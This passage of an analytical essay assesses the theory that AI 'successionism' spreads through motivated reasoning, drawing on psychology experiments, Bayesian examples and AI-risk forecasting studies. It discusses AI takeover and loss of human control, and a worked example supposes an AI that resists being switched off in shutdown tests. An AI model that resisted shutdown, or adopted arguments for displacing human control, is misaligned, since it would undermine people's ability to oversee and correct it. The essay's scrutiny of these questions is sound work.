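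Kulveit conceded that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the "doom memeplex", the cluster of ideas about AI catastrophe that spread together, and said he has a bunch of notes on it but nothing close to a draft. He thought the subject was less neglected because Valentine had already written about it. He agreed that he should have used several examples but defended using a real one, because readers who get only the abstract theory don't see the point of it. He added that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it.

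This last remark is in tension with Kulveit's hope that readers who understand the process will be better able to resist successionism. If such explanations weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, a reader whose sympathy for successionism fades after reading his post has learned nothing about whether successionism is wrong. He presumably wouldn't want people to stop worrying about extinction because of a similar post.

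The theory could still be true of both camps, since each may include people who believe what comforts them. If so, neither camp can use it to show that the other is mistaken.

### Whether the method undermines every belief

Another commenter argued that Kulveit's approach, applied consistently, would undermine almost all beliefs. The commenter appealed to process reliabilism, a philosophical theory on which a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, such as good eyesight, rather than an unreliable one, such as wishful thinking. Almost any belief would fail this test if we assumed from the start that people reached it by seeking comfort and ignored the possibility that they reasoned well. The commenter thought that most people reach their views on succession at least partly by reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-term future.

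Kulveit replied that he doesn't think comfort explains why people accept most ideas. For example, people accept the rule about stopping at red lights because it is useful. He thinks successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events, build things or cooperate. He also doesn't think its ingredients are popular enough to explain its spread, since some of them, such as misanthropy, put people off.

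This test is too broad. The belief that it is wrong to eat animals doesn't help anyone predict events or build things either, and it may have spread partly because the arguments for it are good. So Kulveit also needs to show that the arguments for successionism are bad. He says that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and that close to zero philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. Their lack of support is some evidence against these views, although few philosophers may have considered the question carefully.

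Kulveit's psychological explanation depends on the rebuttal he left to an appendix, because if the arguments for successionism were good, people might accept it just because they understood them. Ngo's order, with the rebuttal before the psychology, is therefore more logical as well as more polite.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

According to a University of Groningen textbook, people commit the genetic fallacy when they confuse something's origin with its justification. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the smoking ban in Nazi Germany. The ban's origin doesn't count against smoking bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. The mistake can also favour a belief, as when someone trusts a remedy because it is ancient.

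In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a related mistake, which is to assume that an opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error instead of refuting the argument. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells his story of Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone. According to FEE, an American educational foundation, Lewis's real examples were Freudians who traced opinions to complexes and Marxists who traced them to class.

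Lewis's remedy was to check the belief before explaining it. If a man thinks he has a large bank balance, someone has to go through his accounts to find out whether he is right, because studying his psychology won't settle it. It is worth asking whether he was thinking wishfully only if the sum turns out to be wrong.

Kulveit says openly that he is explaining successionism, not refuting it, and he offers some counterarguments, so he is not quite a Bulverist. But he advises readers to pause when they meet an elegant solution to their worries about AI, especially one that makes them heroic. Pausing is sensible if they then check the solution, but rejecting the solution because it is comforting would be Bulverism.

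### When a belief's origin is evidence against it

A belief's origin is sometimes evidence about whether it is true. The philosopher Klement describes a legitimate kind of argument that infers a belief's probable truth from the best explanation of why it exists. If ten people who have never met all report seeing the same comet, the best explanation is probably that there was a comet. If all ten read about it in the same newspaper, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

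The origin counts against a belief when the process that produced it would have produced it whether or not it was true. The following equation makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(belief if true) ÷ P(belief if false)

Suppose a man who can't follow the technical debate thinks attempts to control AI are equally likely to succeed or fail. He then learns that an engineer expects them to fail. If engineers like her would reach this view 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, he should raise his estimate of the chance of failure from 50% to 80%. But if he then discovers that her job depends on her pessimism, and that she would have reached the same view 80% of the time whether or not it was true, her opinion is not evidence either way and he should go back to 50%.

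But he shouldn't go below 50% unless engineers like her are more likely to expect failure when control will succeed than when it will fail. A suspicious origin usually cancels the support a person's opinion would have given, but it doesn't change the other evidence. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a LessWrong essay, similarly distinguishes what first caused a belief from all the evidence now known for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, which was a poor reason to believe in it, but chemists later had much better reasons.

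The test needs some adjustment for successionism, because "AI succession would be good" is a value judgement and there may be no agreed way to tell whether it is true. But whether succession is good ought to depend on what the successors are like. If someone would approve of any AI that seemed likely to take over, whether kind or cruel, conscious or not, their approval does not depend on anything that could make succession good. Faggella would reject a successor with no experiences, so he does better on this test than someone who would embrace whichever AI arrived.

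### Observations that would test the theory

A third critic of Kulveit's post complained that "it's convenient for my enemies to believe it" is a very old way of explaining an idea's spread. The critic thinks most people interested in memetics want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, so they don't run experiments or make predictions that could fail. Kulveit's post does make a prediction about closeness to AGI and its builders, but he doesn't say how to measure that closeness.

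| What to observe | Result that would support Kulveit | Result that would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' views before and after they join an AI company | They become more favourable to succession after joining | They held the same views before |
| The same people's views as they come to expect AGI sooner | Their approval of succession rises | Their approval stays the same |
| What successionists felt before they became successionists | Dread, grief or guilt, followed by relief | They were never troubled |
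| The effect of good news about keeping control of AI | Approval falls, though the merits of AI successors are unchanged | Approval stays the same |
| Which AI successors people approve of | Almost any that seem likely to arrive | Only those with particular qualities |

Successionism could be more common inside AI companies simply because successionists are more likely to work there. Suppose that 5% of computer scientists are successionists, and that they are three times as likely as the others to take a job building AI. About 14% of the people in those jobs would then be successionists (15 ÷ 110), even if nobody had changed their mind. To find out whether the work changes people's views, researchers would have to follow a group of people over time. A single case, such as Barnett's change of views since 2023, isn't enough.

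Some evidence counts against the theory, or at least limits it. One commenter suggested that Kulveit was assuming other people's minds work like his own, since many successionists have so much faith in progress that they never feel the fear or sadness he describes. If so, they have no dissonance to relieve, and faith in progress alone would explain their view. Kulveit treats that faith as only one side of a conflict.

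Another commenter, who said they did not work in AI, sympathised with successionism on the grounds that humans may well destroy themselves with some other technology, in which case AI would at least leave some intelligence in the solar system. A reply noted that only the first of the five tensions is specific to people who build AI. Successionists outside AI therefore don't refute the theory, but this also makes it harder to test, because almost anyone could feel at least one of the other four tensions. To be testable, the theory has to predict that successionism is more common where the tension is greater.

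The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, called future machines humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s, when few people expected AGI soon. Sutton, too, was open to succession by 2015. Fear of imminent AGI can't easily explain such early views. But Kulveit says that cultural evolution mostly reuses old ideas, and his theory is about why they spread, so it would explain recent converts better than the pioneers.

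Researchers could test the link between forecasts and values most directly by seeing how people respond to good news about control. Someone may dislike AI succession and still prefer a worthy successor to extinction. If she learns that humans can keep control, she has a better option and will reasonably stop supporting succession. Researchers should therefore ask whether succession would be good in itself, and not just whether people should prepare for it. If people's answers to that question changed when only the forecast had changed, the shift would be hard to explain without something like the motive Kulveit describes.

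## Experiments on approving of what seems inevitable

Kulveit's theory requires that people sometimes approve of an outcome because they expect it. Expectation and approval are correlated. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) cites a correlation of 0.51 between expecting a candidate to win the 1980 US presidential election and preferring him (0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one). But Ronald Reagan's supporters may have expected him to win because they wanted him to, which would produce the same correlation. To find out whether expectation causes approval, researchers have to change what people expect without changing the outcome itself.

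### Changing the odds

In the week before the 2000 election, Kay and colleagues gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University. It began with a forecast from a group of experts who had supposedly predicted the last four presidential elections to within 1%. Each person read one of five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a scale from 1 to 9.

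Republicans liked the idea of a Bush presidency more when experts had him ahead, and they also warmed to Gore as his chances improved. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell, but their shift towards Bush was modest and only marginally significant. Liking a favourite less when he seems likely to lose is called "sour grapes", after Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes she couldn't reach weren't ripe. Warming to an opponent who seems likely to win is called a "sweet lemon".

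People who supported neither party showed no significant shift. If the forecast worked only by making people want to back the popular candidate, these voters should have been the easiest to sway. Kay and colleagues think they didn't care enough about the result to need to rationalize it.

Party still affected ratings far more than the forecast did, and Republicans rated Bush much higher than Democrats did. Kay and colleagues reported significance tests but no standard measure of effect size, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the shifts than for their size.

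Readers of a forecast that Bush will get 51% of the vote also learn that many people support him, which might be a reason to think better of him. To avoid this problem, the second experiment used tuition fees instead. 203 Stanford students were told that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in fees over the next three years. The change was either a rise or a cut, and either large or small. Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it was, even if it was a rise, but likelihood made no difference to their ratings of a small change. They always preferred cuts to rises, so a high likelihood made them mind a large rise less but didn't make them want one.

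In 1991 the psychologists McGuire and McGuire had looked for the same effect with events such as a rise in ticket prices for big sports matches, but didn't find it. This may be because students who didn't care about ticket prices had no need to come to terms with an increase.

The tuition result has a possible explanation that doesn't involve rationalization. A student who hears that a large rise is 80% likely may conclude that the university badly needs the money. Small rises should have prompted the same thought, although students may not bother to think about the reasons for a small one. Students also evidently didn't take the stated odds at face value, and the 20% and 50% versions left them with nearly the same belief. When Kay and colleagues asked 183 other students how likely the change seemed, the average answers on a nine-point scale were 4.3 for the 20% version, 4.6 for the 50% version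 and 6.0 for the 80% version.

### Certain and almost certain

Making an unwelcome outcome seem likely can also make people resist it. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for people's tendency to value a freedom more when someone restricts it. In a 1960s experiment, people choosing a record as a gift wanted one of the records more after learning they couldn't have it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) suggests that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they might still avoid it.

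They first told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that it would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

Compared with students who had read only the experts' view, those who thought the law was certain liked it more, and those who thought it was merely probable liked it less. Across all students, the drop in approval in the "probable" group just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the groups were small. The pattern was clear among students who drove a lot. Certainty raised their approval by a standardized coefficient of 0.41, and a remaining chance of defeat lowered it by 0.40 (0 would mean no difference). Students who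 seldom drove showed neither effect.

A law that is certain to pass might look like a better law because nobody seems to oppose it. To test this explanation, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving. Some read that the ban was planned for the United States, and others that it was planned for India. If certainty were only a sign of quality, a definite ban should have been equally persuasive in either country. But participants who read about a definite American ban said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than did those who read about a definite Indian ban. It mattered more to them when officials might still reject the American ban, and it made no difference whether the chance of rejection was "quite small" or "reasonable".

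Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that fighting a restriction is pointless if one can't do anything about it. If there is a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates a person to fight.

This doesn't fit easily with the earlier experiments. Students minded a large tuition rise less when it had an 80% chance of happening than when it had a 20% chance, even though 80% was not certain. One possible reason is that speed limits and phone bans take away something people are used to doing. Another is that Laurin and colleagues told people that officials could still vote the law down, whereas students given the trustees' percentages had nobody to persuade. If the second reason is right, the probability matters less than whether people can see a way to prevent the outcome. "There is an 80%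 chance that AI will replace us" and "AI will replace us unless governments agree to stop it" could express the same forecast but produce opposite reactions.

Whether people notice a restriction may also affect whether they approve of it. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Most people encounter AI as a helpful product, such as an app that drafts their emails, which doesn't draw their attention to any loss of human control.

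### When the outcome arrives

People may also come to view an expected change more favourably when it takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies that tested this.

San Francisco residents surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more positive about it than residents surveyed just before. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, only 29 people answered the first survey and 50 answered the second. They were also different people, so the second group might have liked the ban better all along.

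*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science, 2018) describes the other two studies, which followed the same people over time. Smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, including parks and restaurant patios, where a new law was about to ban it. Those who answered again after the law took effect lowered their estimates for the banned places, while those who answered again just before it took effect did not change theirs. Laurin interprets the lower estimates as a way of playing down how much the law affected them, though a few days of obeying it might also have influenced their memories.

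Laurin registered the third study's design and analysis in advance, then surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes towards his presidency improved once he took office. People who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration showed the same improvement, so admiration for the ceremony doesn't explain it. The change seemed to depend on how real the presidency now felt.

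Trump's inauguration began his presidency but can hardly have made it seem much more likely, since he had won the election more than two months earlier. Laurin's field studies therefore show an extra shift toward approval when a forecast comes true, but not that the forecast itself makes people approve. She concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate the opposition to it afterwards.

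Much of the approval for AI succession might then come only after humans had lost the power to reverse it. Today's opinion polls would be a poor guide to what people would say by then. Their later answers would also be weak evidence of whether succession was good, since they might have come to approve of whichever successors they got.

The size of the shift also seems to vary with the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, which discusses Laurin's work, notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, while the court's legalization of same-sex marriage moved attitudes less.

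### Inferring "ought" without a wish

In these studies, everyone who came to terms with an unwelcome outcome had something to gain by feeling better about it. But people can also conclude that something ought to be so because it is so, without any such motive. *Bias in Explanation Underlies “Is”-to-“Ought” Inferences* (Tworek and Cimpian, 2016) attributes this habit to how people explain ordinary facts.

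Tworek and Cimpian call the preference for explaining a thing by its own nature an "inherence bias". For example, when asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most people think first of the roses' beauty and sweet smell. That explanation makes the custom seem natural and almost inevitable, which can easily lead to the thought that people ought to give roses. A better explanation is that flower sellers needed something they could import in bulk in February, which makes it obvious that the custom might have been different.

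In Tworek and Cimpian's first study, 122 adults read short factual passages about common habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and said whether things should be that way. Those who preferred inherent explanations for other everyday facts were more likely to say yes. The correlation was 0.30 and remained after the researchers controlled for education, intelligence, politics and belief that the world is just. An unpublished replication attempt with 74 people found a correlation of only 0.18, which could have been due to chance.

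A second study, with 112 adults, found the link for typical behaviour but not for unusual behaviour, so participants weren't just agreeing with every "should". Tworek and Cimpian repeated the study with 168 people and a plan registered in advance, and again found the difference between typical and unusual behaviour. The difference disappeared in another study, where the two kinds of behaviour were closer in frequency.

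Two experiments tested whether the explanations cause the judgements. In one, 267 adults filled in a questionnaire, and half of them got a version full of historical explanations, such as that paper is rectangular only by accident. This group then rated common habits 5.45 out of 9 on average for being good or as they should be, while the others rated them 5.78. The difference is 0.27 standard deviations, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who hadn't read the historical explanations would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. However, the historical version also made people trust their first thoughts less in general, which might account for some of the effect.

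The other experiment, with 48 children aged four to seven, is more precise because it changed only how a fact was explained. Children heard, for instance, either that brides wear white because white is really bright, or that an important queen once wore it and everyone copied her. After the first kind of explanation, they were 0.36 standard deviations more inclined to think that things should be as they are, partly because that explanation made the facts seem harder to change.

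Arguments for AI succession often use inherent explanations, such as Sutton's appeal to superior intelligence and Verdon's to thermodynamics. Someone could instead explain the same events as a race among a handful of companies, under rules that governments wrote and could rewrite. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, people who hear the inherent explanations will be more likely to conclude that AI should take over, even if they don't fear AI or work in the industry.

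But AI succession is not yet typical. Humans still run things, and the inherent explanation for this is that humans are clever. In the repeated study, people with a stronger inherence bias were also slightly more likely to disapprove of unusual behaviour. The same bias may therefore make people object to AI succession today and approve of it once machines have been in charge for a while. It could already make people more likely to approve of using AI at work, which is becoming normal.

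### From tuition fees to human replacement

People rationalized only outcomes that mattered to them, and few outcomes would matter more than losing control of the future, so the effect could be stronger for AI than for tuition fees. But the experiments covered a narrow range of unwelcome events. A student can survive a large rise in fees, and a Democrat could hope to vote Bush out after four years. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize something as abhorrent as a law under which the state arranged all marriages, even if it were certain to pass, and human extinction is presumably worse.

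Yudkowsky was nearly certain of an outcome he continued to hate. His case can't refute a tendency found in groups, but it shows that near-certainty doesn't always bring approval. Gentler forms of succession, in which people live comfortably while AIs make the decisions, would be easier to accept.

The shifts were also small compared with the change in attitude that Kulveit describes. Someone who moves from calling AI succession "terrible" to calling it "very bad" has adjusted to it as Kay's students adjusted to higher fees, but she hasn't become a successionist. The experiments measured attitudes within minutes, and the field studies within days or weeks. Small shifts might add up over ten years of hearing that AI can't be stopped, but they might equally wear off, or the message might provoke a backlash.

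The larger difference is that people disagree about AI. Kay and colleagues' respondents heard from a single group of experts with an excellent record, but people who follow AI hear estimates of the risk of a takeover that range from 1% to near-certainty. Most of them will think that AI succession is possible and that someone might prevent it. Drivers resisted a new speed limit under roughly those conditions. So the tendency to approve of the inevitable should be weak in the general public and stronger among people who no longer doubt the outcome, such as engineers whose colleagues all treat superintelligence as certain.

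Claims that AI is inevitable may backfire with readers who only half believe them. A reader convinced by the Mechanize essay may make peace with full automation, but one who half believes it has learned that something she dislikes is probably coming and that people are still arguing about it, so she may oppose it more strongly than before. Laurin and colleagues suggest something similar about the Middle East uprisings of their time, that people may put up with a regime while it seems permanent and turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall. If one major country halted its most advanced AI projects, people elsewhere might find the technology less acceptable simply because it no longer seemed unstoppable.

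The same findings apply to the people a halt would restrict. While a ban on large training runs is only a proposal, developers will probably value their freedom to do them more than usual. If governments made the ban definite and enforced it, some of those developers might decide that they hadn't needed such large runs anyway, as the Ontario smokers seemed to decide about the patios. A halt may therefore meet less opposition once in force than it does today, which would make it somewhat easier to sustain but no easier to pass.

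To test this directly for AI, researchers would describe the same successors to everyone, so that no group had extra reasons to like or dislike them. They would tell some people that succession is certain, others that it is very likely but that governments could still prevent it, and others nothing about its likelihood. As in a test of Kulveit's theory, they should ask separately whether succession would be good and what people should do about it, because someone convinced that AI can't be stopped may reasonably stop supporting a pause without liking succession any better.

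## Evidence on whether wishes shape forecasts about AI

The experiments on elections and tuition fees changed what people expected and then measured what they wanted. A test for desirability bias has to do the reverse, changing what people want and then measuring what they expect. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, searched for experiments of this kind and found only 17 reports, which they considered surprisingly thin support for such a popular idea.

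### Cards, darts and quizzes

Surveys had long shown that people tend to expect what they want. In 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the US presidential election, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a win for Hoover. But Krizan and Windschitl left such surveys out of their review. These figures don't show that the wish came first. Voters may have heard things about a candidate that made him seem both admirable and popular, and Hoover's supporters may have wrongly expected him to win because many of their neighbours were Republicans.

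Most of the experiments used games of chance. In 1951 Marks gave children packs of cards and told them what proportion were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won a point in some packs and lost one in others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Students who played the same game two years later were less hopeful. Across all the packs, 61% expected a picture card when it would win and 48% when it would lose.

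Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it, roughly the difference between 60% and 40% of people predicting it. But when researchers asked for a probability, the average effect across nine samples was 0.01 standard deviations, or practically zero. Someone who knows that half the cards in a deck have pictures can say "50%" whichever kind they want to draw. If they have to predict which kind they will draw, both guesses are equally good, so they may as well pick the one they want.

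People who think there is about a 50% chance that humans can control AI may give the answer they prefer when they must answer yes or no. Their wishes would then affect their answer but not how likely they think control is.

Card experiments are a poor model for forecasts about AI because everyone knows the proportions of cards in the deck. Krizan and Windschitl could combine only five experiments, with 409 participants in all, on less predictable events such as contests. Wanting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, which means that someone who wanted it would give a higher estimate than someone who didn't about 56% of the time. The results varied a lot. In two experiments, people arbitrarily assigned to a darts team rated their own players' chances of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team rated them. But promising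 people a lottery ticket if the stock market moved by a certain amount didn't change how likely they thought the move was.

In another experiment, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant did better at estimating numbers of dots. The prize didn't affect their forecasts before the contest began, but it did after they heard who had won the first round, apparently because they used that small piece of news to support the result they wanted. This fits Kunda's view that people need some evidence before their wishes can shape their beliefs.

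Krizan and Windschitl also ran an experiment in which students earned more if their teammate won a quiz. The students overestimated their teammate's chances on easy subjects, such as fast-food chains, and underestimated them on hard ones, such as baroque music, with no overall bias towards the teammate. They had probably thought about how little their teammate knew about baroque music and forgotten that the opponent knew just as little. Someone forecasting whether people will keep control of AI could make the same mistake by focusing on how hard the engineers' job is and forgetting that taking over the world would be hard for an AI too. This would make the forecast too pessimistic without any influence from the forecaster's wishes.

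### Whether anyone will check

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that wishes distort predictions less than other opinions because a prediction can turn out to be embarrassingly wrong. This protection is weak for forecasts about superintelligence, because nobody can check them for years and nobody would survive the worst outcome to point out who had been wrong.

Even frequent feedback doesn't always reduce wishful thinking. Massey and two colleagues (2011) had sports fans predict results throughout a season, rewarded them for accuracy and gave them plenty of feedback. The fans were as overoptimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers point out that experience helps people tell strong teams from weak ones, but also gives them more material to justify a hopeful prediction. An engineer who has worked on AI for 20 years may therefore be no less biased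 than a newcomer, despite knowing much more.

Krizan and Windschitl excluded outcomes that people could influence, because wanting such an outcome can be a legitimate reason to forecast that it is more likely. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so is more likely to win. Researchers who want AI to stay under control may likewise work harder on controlling it, and they can reasonably include the effect of that work in their forecasts. The head of a large AI company can reasonably adjust a forecast for their own influence much more than a member of the public can.

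### Moral views and factual beliefs

The wish to win a few dollars or a place in a darts team is very weak compared with a conviction about whether humanity should make way for AI. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) studied moral convictions directly, using real controversies such as capital punishment and versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by killing one. The more strongly participants thought an act was wrong regardless of its results, the less good they expected it to do.

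This correlation alone could mean that people condemn acts because they think the acts do no good, since few people separate the two judgements as fully as the question requires. So Liu and Ditto also had people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was morally right or morally wrong in itself. The essays gave no information about its costs or benefits, but they changed what readers believed about both. Readers might have taken an angry essay against capital punishment as evidence that it doesn't work, which would not require motivated reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that moral argument can change factual beliefs.

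People's factual beliefs matched their moral views most closely when they had strong moral convictions and thought they were well informed. Liu and Ditto called this "particularly disheartening", according to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*. It is also discouraging for the debate about AI, since most of the well-known participants fit the description. In a later chapter, *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that people confuse what is morally good with what is practically good, so groups with different values come to believe different facts. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to keep digital minds in servitude might conclude that trying to control them would fail anyway, while someone who thinks it reckless to build them might conclude that they wouldn't cure many diseases.

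People may not regard motivated reasoning as a fault. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence doesn't support, such as the belief that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. A researcher might feel that she owes it to her children to believe that humans will stay in control of AI. She might admit that her hopes had influenced her forecast and see nothing wrong with that.

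### Telling a motive from a prior belief

Suppose a successionist and an opponent of succession read the same report about AI control and come away as far apart as before. It is tempting to conclude that at least one of them is seeing what they want to see. But suppose they began with different estimates of the chance that control will fail. One put the odds at 4:1 (80%) and the other at 1:4 (20%). The report describes a test result that is twice as likely if control will fail as if it will succeed. Each of them should therefore double their odds:

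- 4:1 becomes 8:1, or 89%.
- 1:4 becomes 1:2, or 33%.

Suppose two people put the chance that control of AI will fail at 80% and 20%, and both see a result that is twice as likely if control will fail. If both reason correctly, they move to 89% and 33%, and the gap between them shrinks only from 60 percentage points to 56. After five independent results of the same strength, they would be at 99% and 89%. So honest people can disagree for a long time, but they should get closer as evidence accumulates, provided they agree on what each result means. If one of them thinks the result is equally likely either way, that person's estimate won't change at all.

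People who judge evidence fairly can also look biased because of their prior beliefs. Psychologists often test for political bias by describing the same study to everyone but varying its conclusion. If people rate the study as better designed when they like its conclusion, this looks like motivated reasoning. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that such experiments often can't show it, because changing the conclusion changes both whether people like the result and whether it fits what they already believe. The same problem arises when researchers attribute one message to different political parties, since people may have reasons other than loyalty to trust their own party more.

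To see how large this effect can be, suppose that half of all shutdown tests are sound and always give the right answer, while the other half give either answer at random. A woman is 80% sure that a certain AI resists being switched off. If a test shows that it does resist, she should think there is a 62% chance that the test was sound (0.40 ÷ 0.65). If the test shows that it doesn't, she should think there is only a 29% chance (0.10 ÷ 0.35). She should therefore consider the test more than twice as likely to be sound when its result matches her belief, even if she hopes that belief is wrong.

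To help separate the effect of wishes from that of differing priors, researchers can compare people who start with the same estimate but want different outcomes. If their estimates diverge after they see the same evidence, differing priors can't be the reason. However, this comparison can miss a bias if wishes shaped the starting estimates years earlier. For example, someone who spent her student days looking for reasons to believe in AI succession may now update correctly on new evidence, but from an unjustified starting estimate.

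### One belief behind both views

A person's wish and forecast can align because both follow from a third belief. Someone who thinks great intelligence brings good values has reason to welcome AI succession, since the successors would be good, and to see little need for control, since an escaped AI would behave well. Yudkowsky held something like this view in 2000, and he gave up both conclusions when he gave up the belief.

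Suppose that 200 researchers include 100 who think intelligence brings good values and 100 who don't. Among those who do, 60% welcome succession and 80% think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Among those who don't, the figures are 10% and 30%. Suppose also that within each group, the people who welcome succession are no more likely than the rest to think a catastrophe unlikely. The whole sample would then look like this:

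| | Number of researchers | Think a catastrophe is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome succession | 70 | 51 (73%) |
| Do not welcome it | 130 | 59 (45%) |

Researchers who asked only about succession and catastrophe would find a gap of 28 percentage points and might attribute it to wishful thinking. The gap would disappear if they also asked whether intelligence brings good values and compared only people who gave the same answer.

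Other shared causes would produce a different pattern. Someone who expects AIs to have aims and feelings of their own may think that they will be hard to control and that they deserve some say in the future, which would combine pessimism about control with sympathy for succession. If a survey included both kinds of people, the two patterns might cancel out, so a correlation near zero wouldn't show that values and forecasts are unrelated.

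### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

The best-known charge of wishful thinking in AI forecasting is about predictions of when AI will arrive. The technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people who look forward to a great technological change tend to predict it for about the last date at which they could still be alive to see it. Some of them have an obvious motive, because they hope the technology will save them from dying.

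Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before they die, and found little sign of this in a collection of past predictions. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. *AI timeline predictions* gives a rougher version of the argument, that most forecasters were probably not in their fifties or sixties and so could expect to live for decades after AI arrived.

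AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked the same data in another way. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive just in time for them to see it, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be close to −1, but it was −0.017. AI Impacts concludes that either the law is very weak for AI or something else is hiding it.

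This is good evidence against Kelly's law, but other wishes could still shape forecasts. A 40-year-old who hopes AI will let him live forever should prefer that it arrive in 20 years rather than 40, so a prediction of 15 to 25 years would suit him well. Other motives would also lead to that range, which is soon enough to interest journalists but too distant for the prediction to be checked next year. Combining hopeful and frightened predictors could also hide a bias if the two groups were biased in different directions.

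Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to an error in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their test of Kelly's law is a separate finding that used the predictors' ages and dates, not their expertise. The predictions were about when AI would arrive, so they can't be used to test whether people who welcomed AI succession made different forecasts of control.

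### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about AI only because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long enough conversation should bring them closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to hold such a conversation. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise an opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

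An existential catastrophe, for this purpose, meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The median estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 were as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the project. Lowering an estimate is a sensible response to such good news, but someone who badly wanted to be less afraid might also do it, so the direction of the change doesn't show whether the participants were responding to the evidence or to that wish.

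Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", which is close to a definition of AI succession. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Most sceptics thus seemed to expect humans to stay in charge for centuries after AI surpassed them at nearly all of these tasks.

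Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached new continents. These starting points work like the 4:1 and 1:4 odds in the example above, and honest people who hold them could disagree for a long time. But Rosenberg and colleagues don't rule out motivated reasoning. They write that so little agreement after so much discussion raises the question of how far beliefs come from explicit argument, from worldviews that are hard to put into words or from other causes, and they refer readers to work by Kunda and others.

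Social influence is one possibility. For each group, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether its own peers had changed their minds about AI. A person may follow her friends to keep their friendship, or because she trusts them to notice what she has missed. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely, but their data can't distinguish the two.

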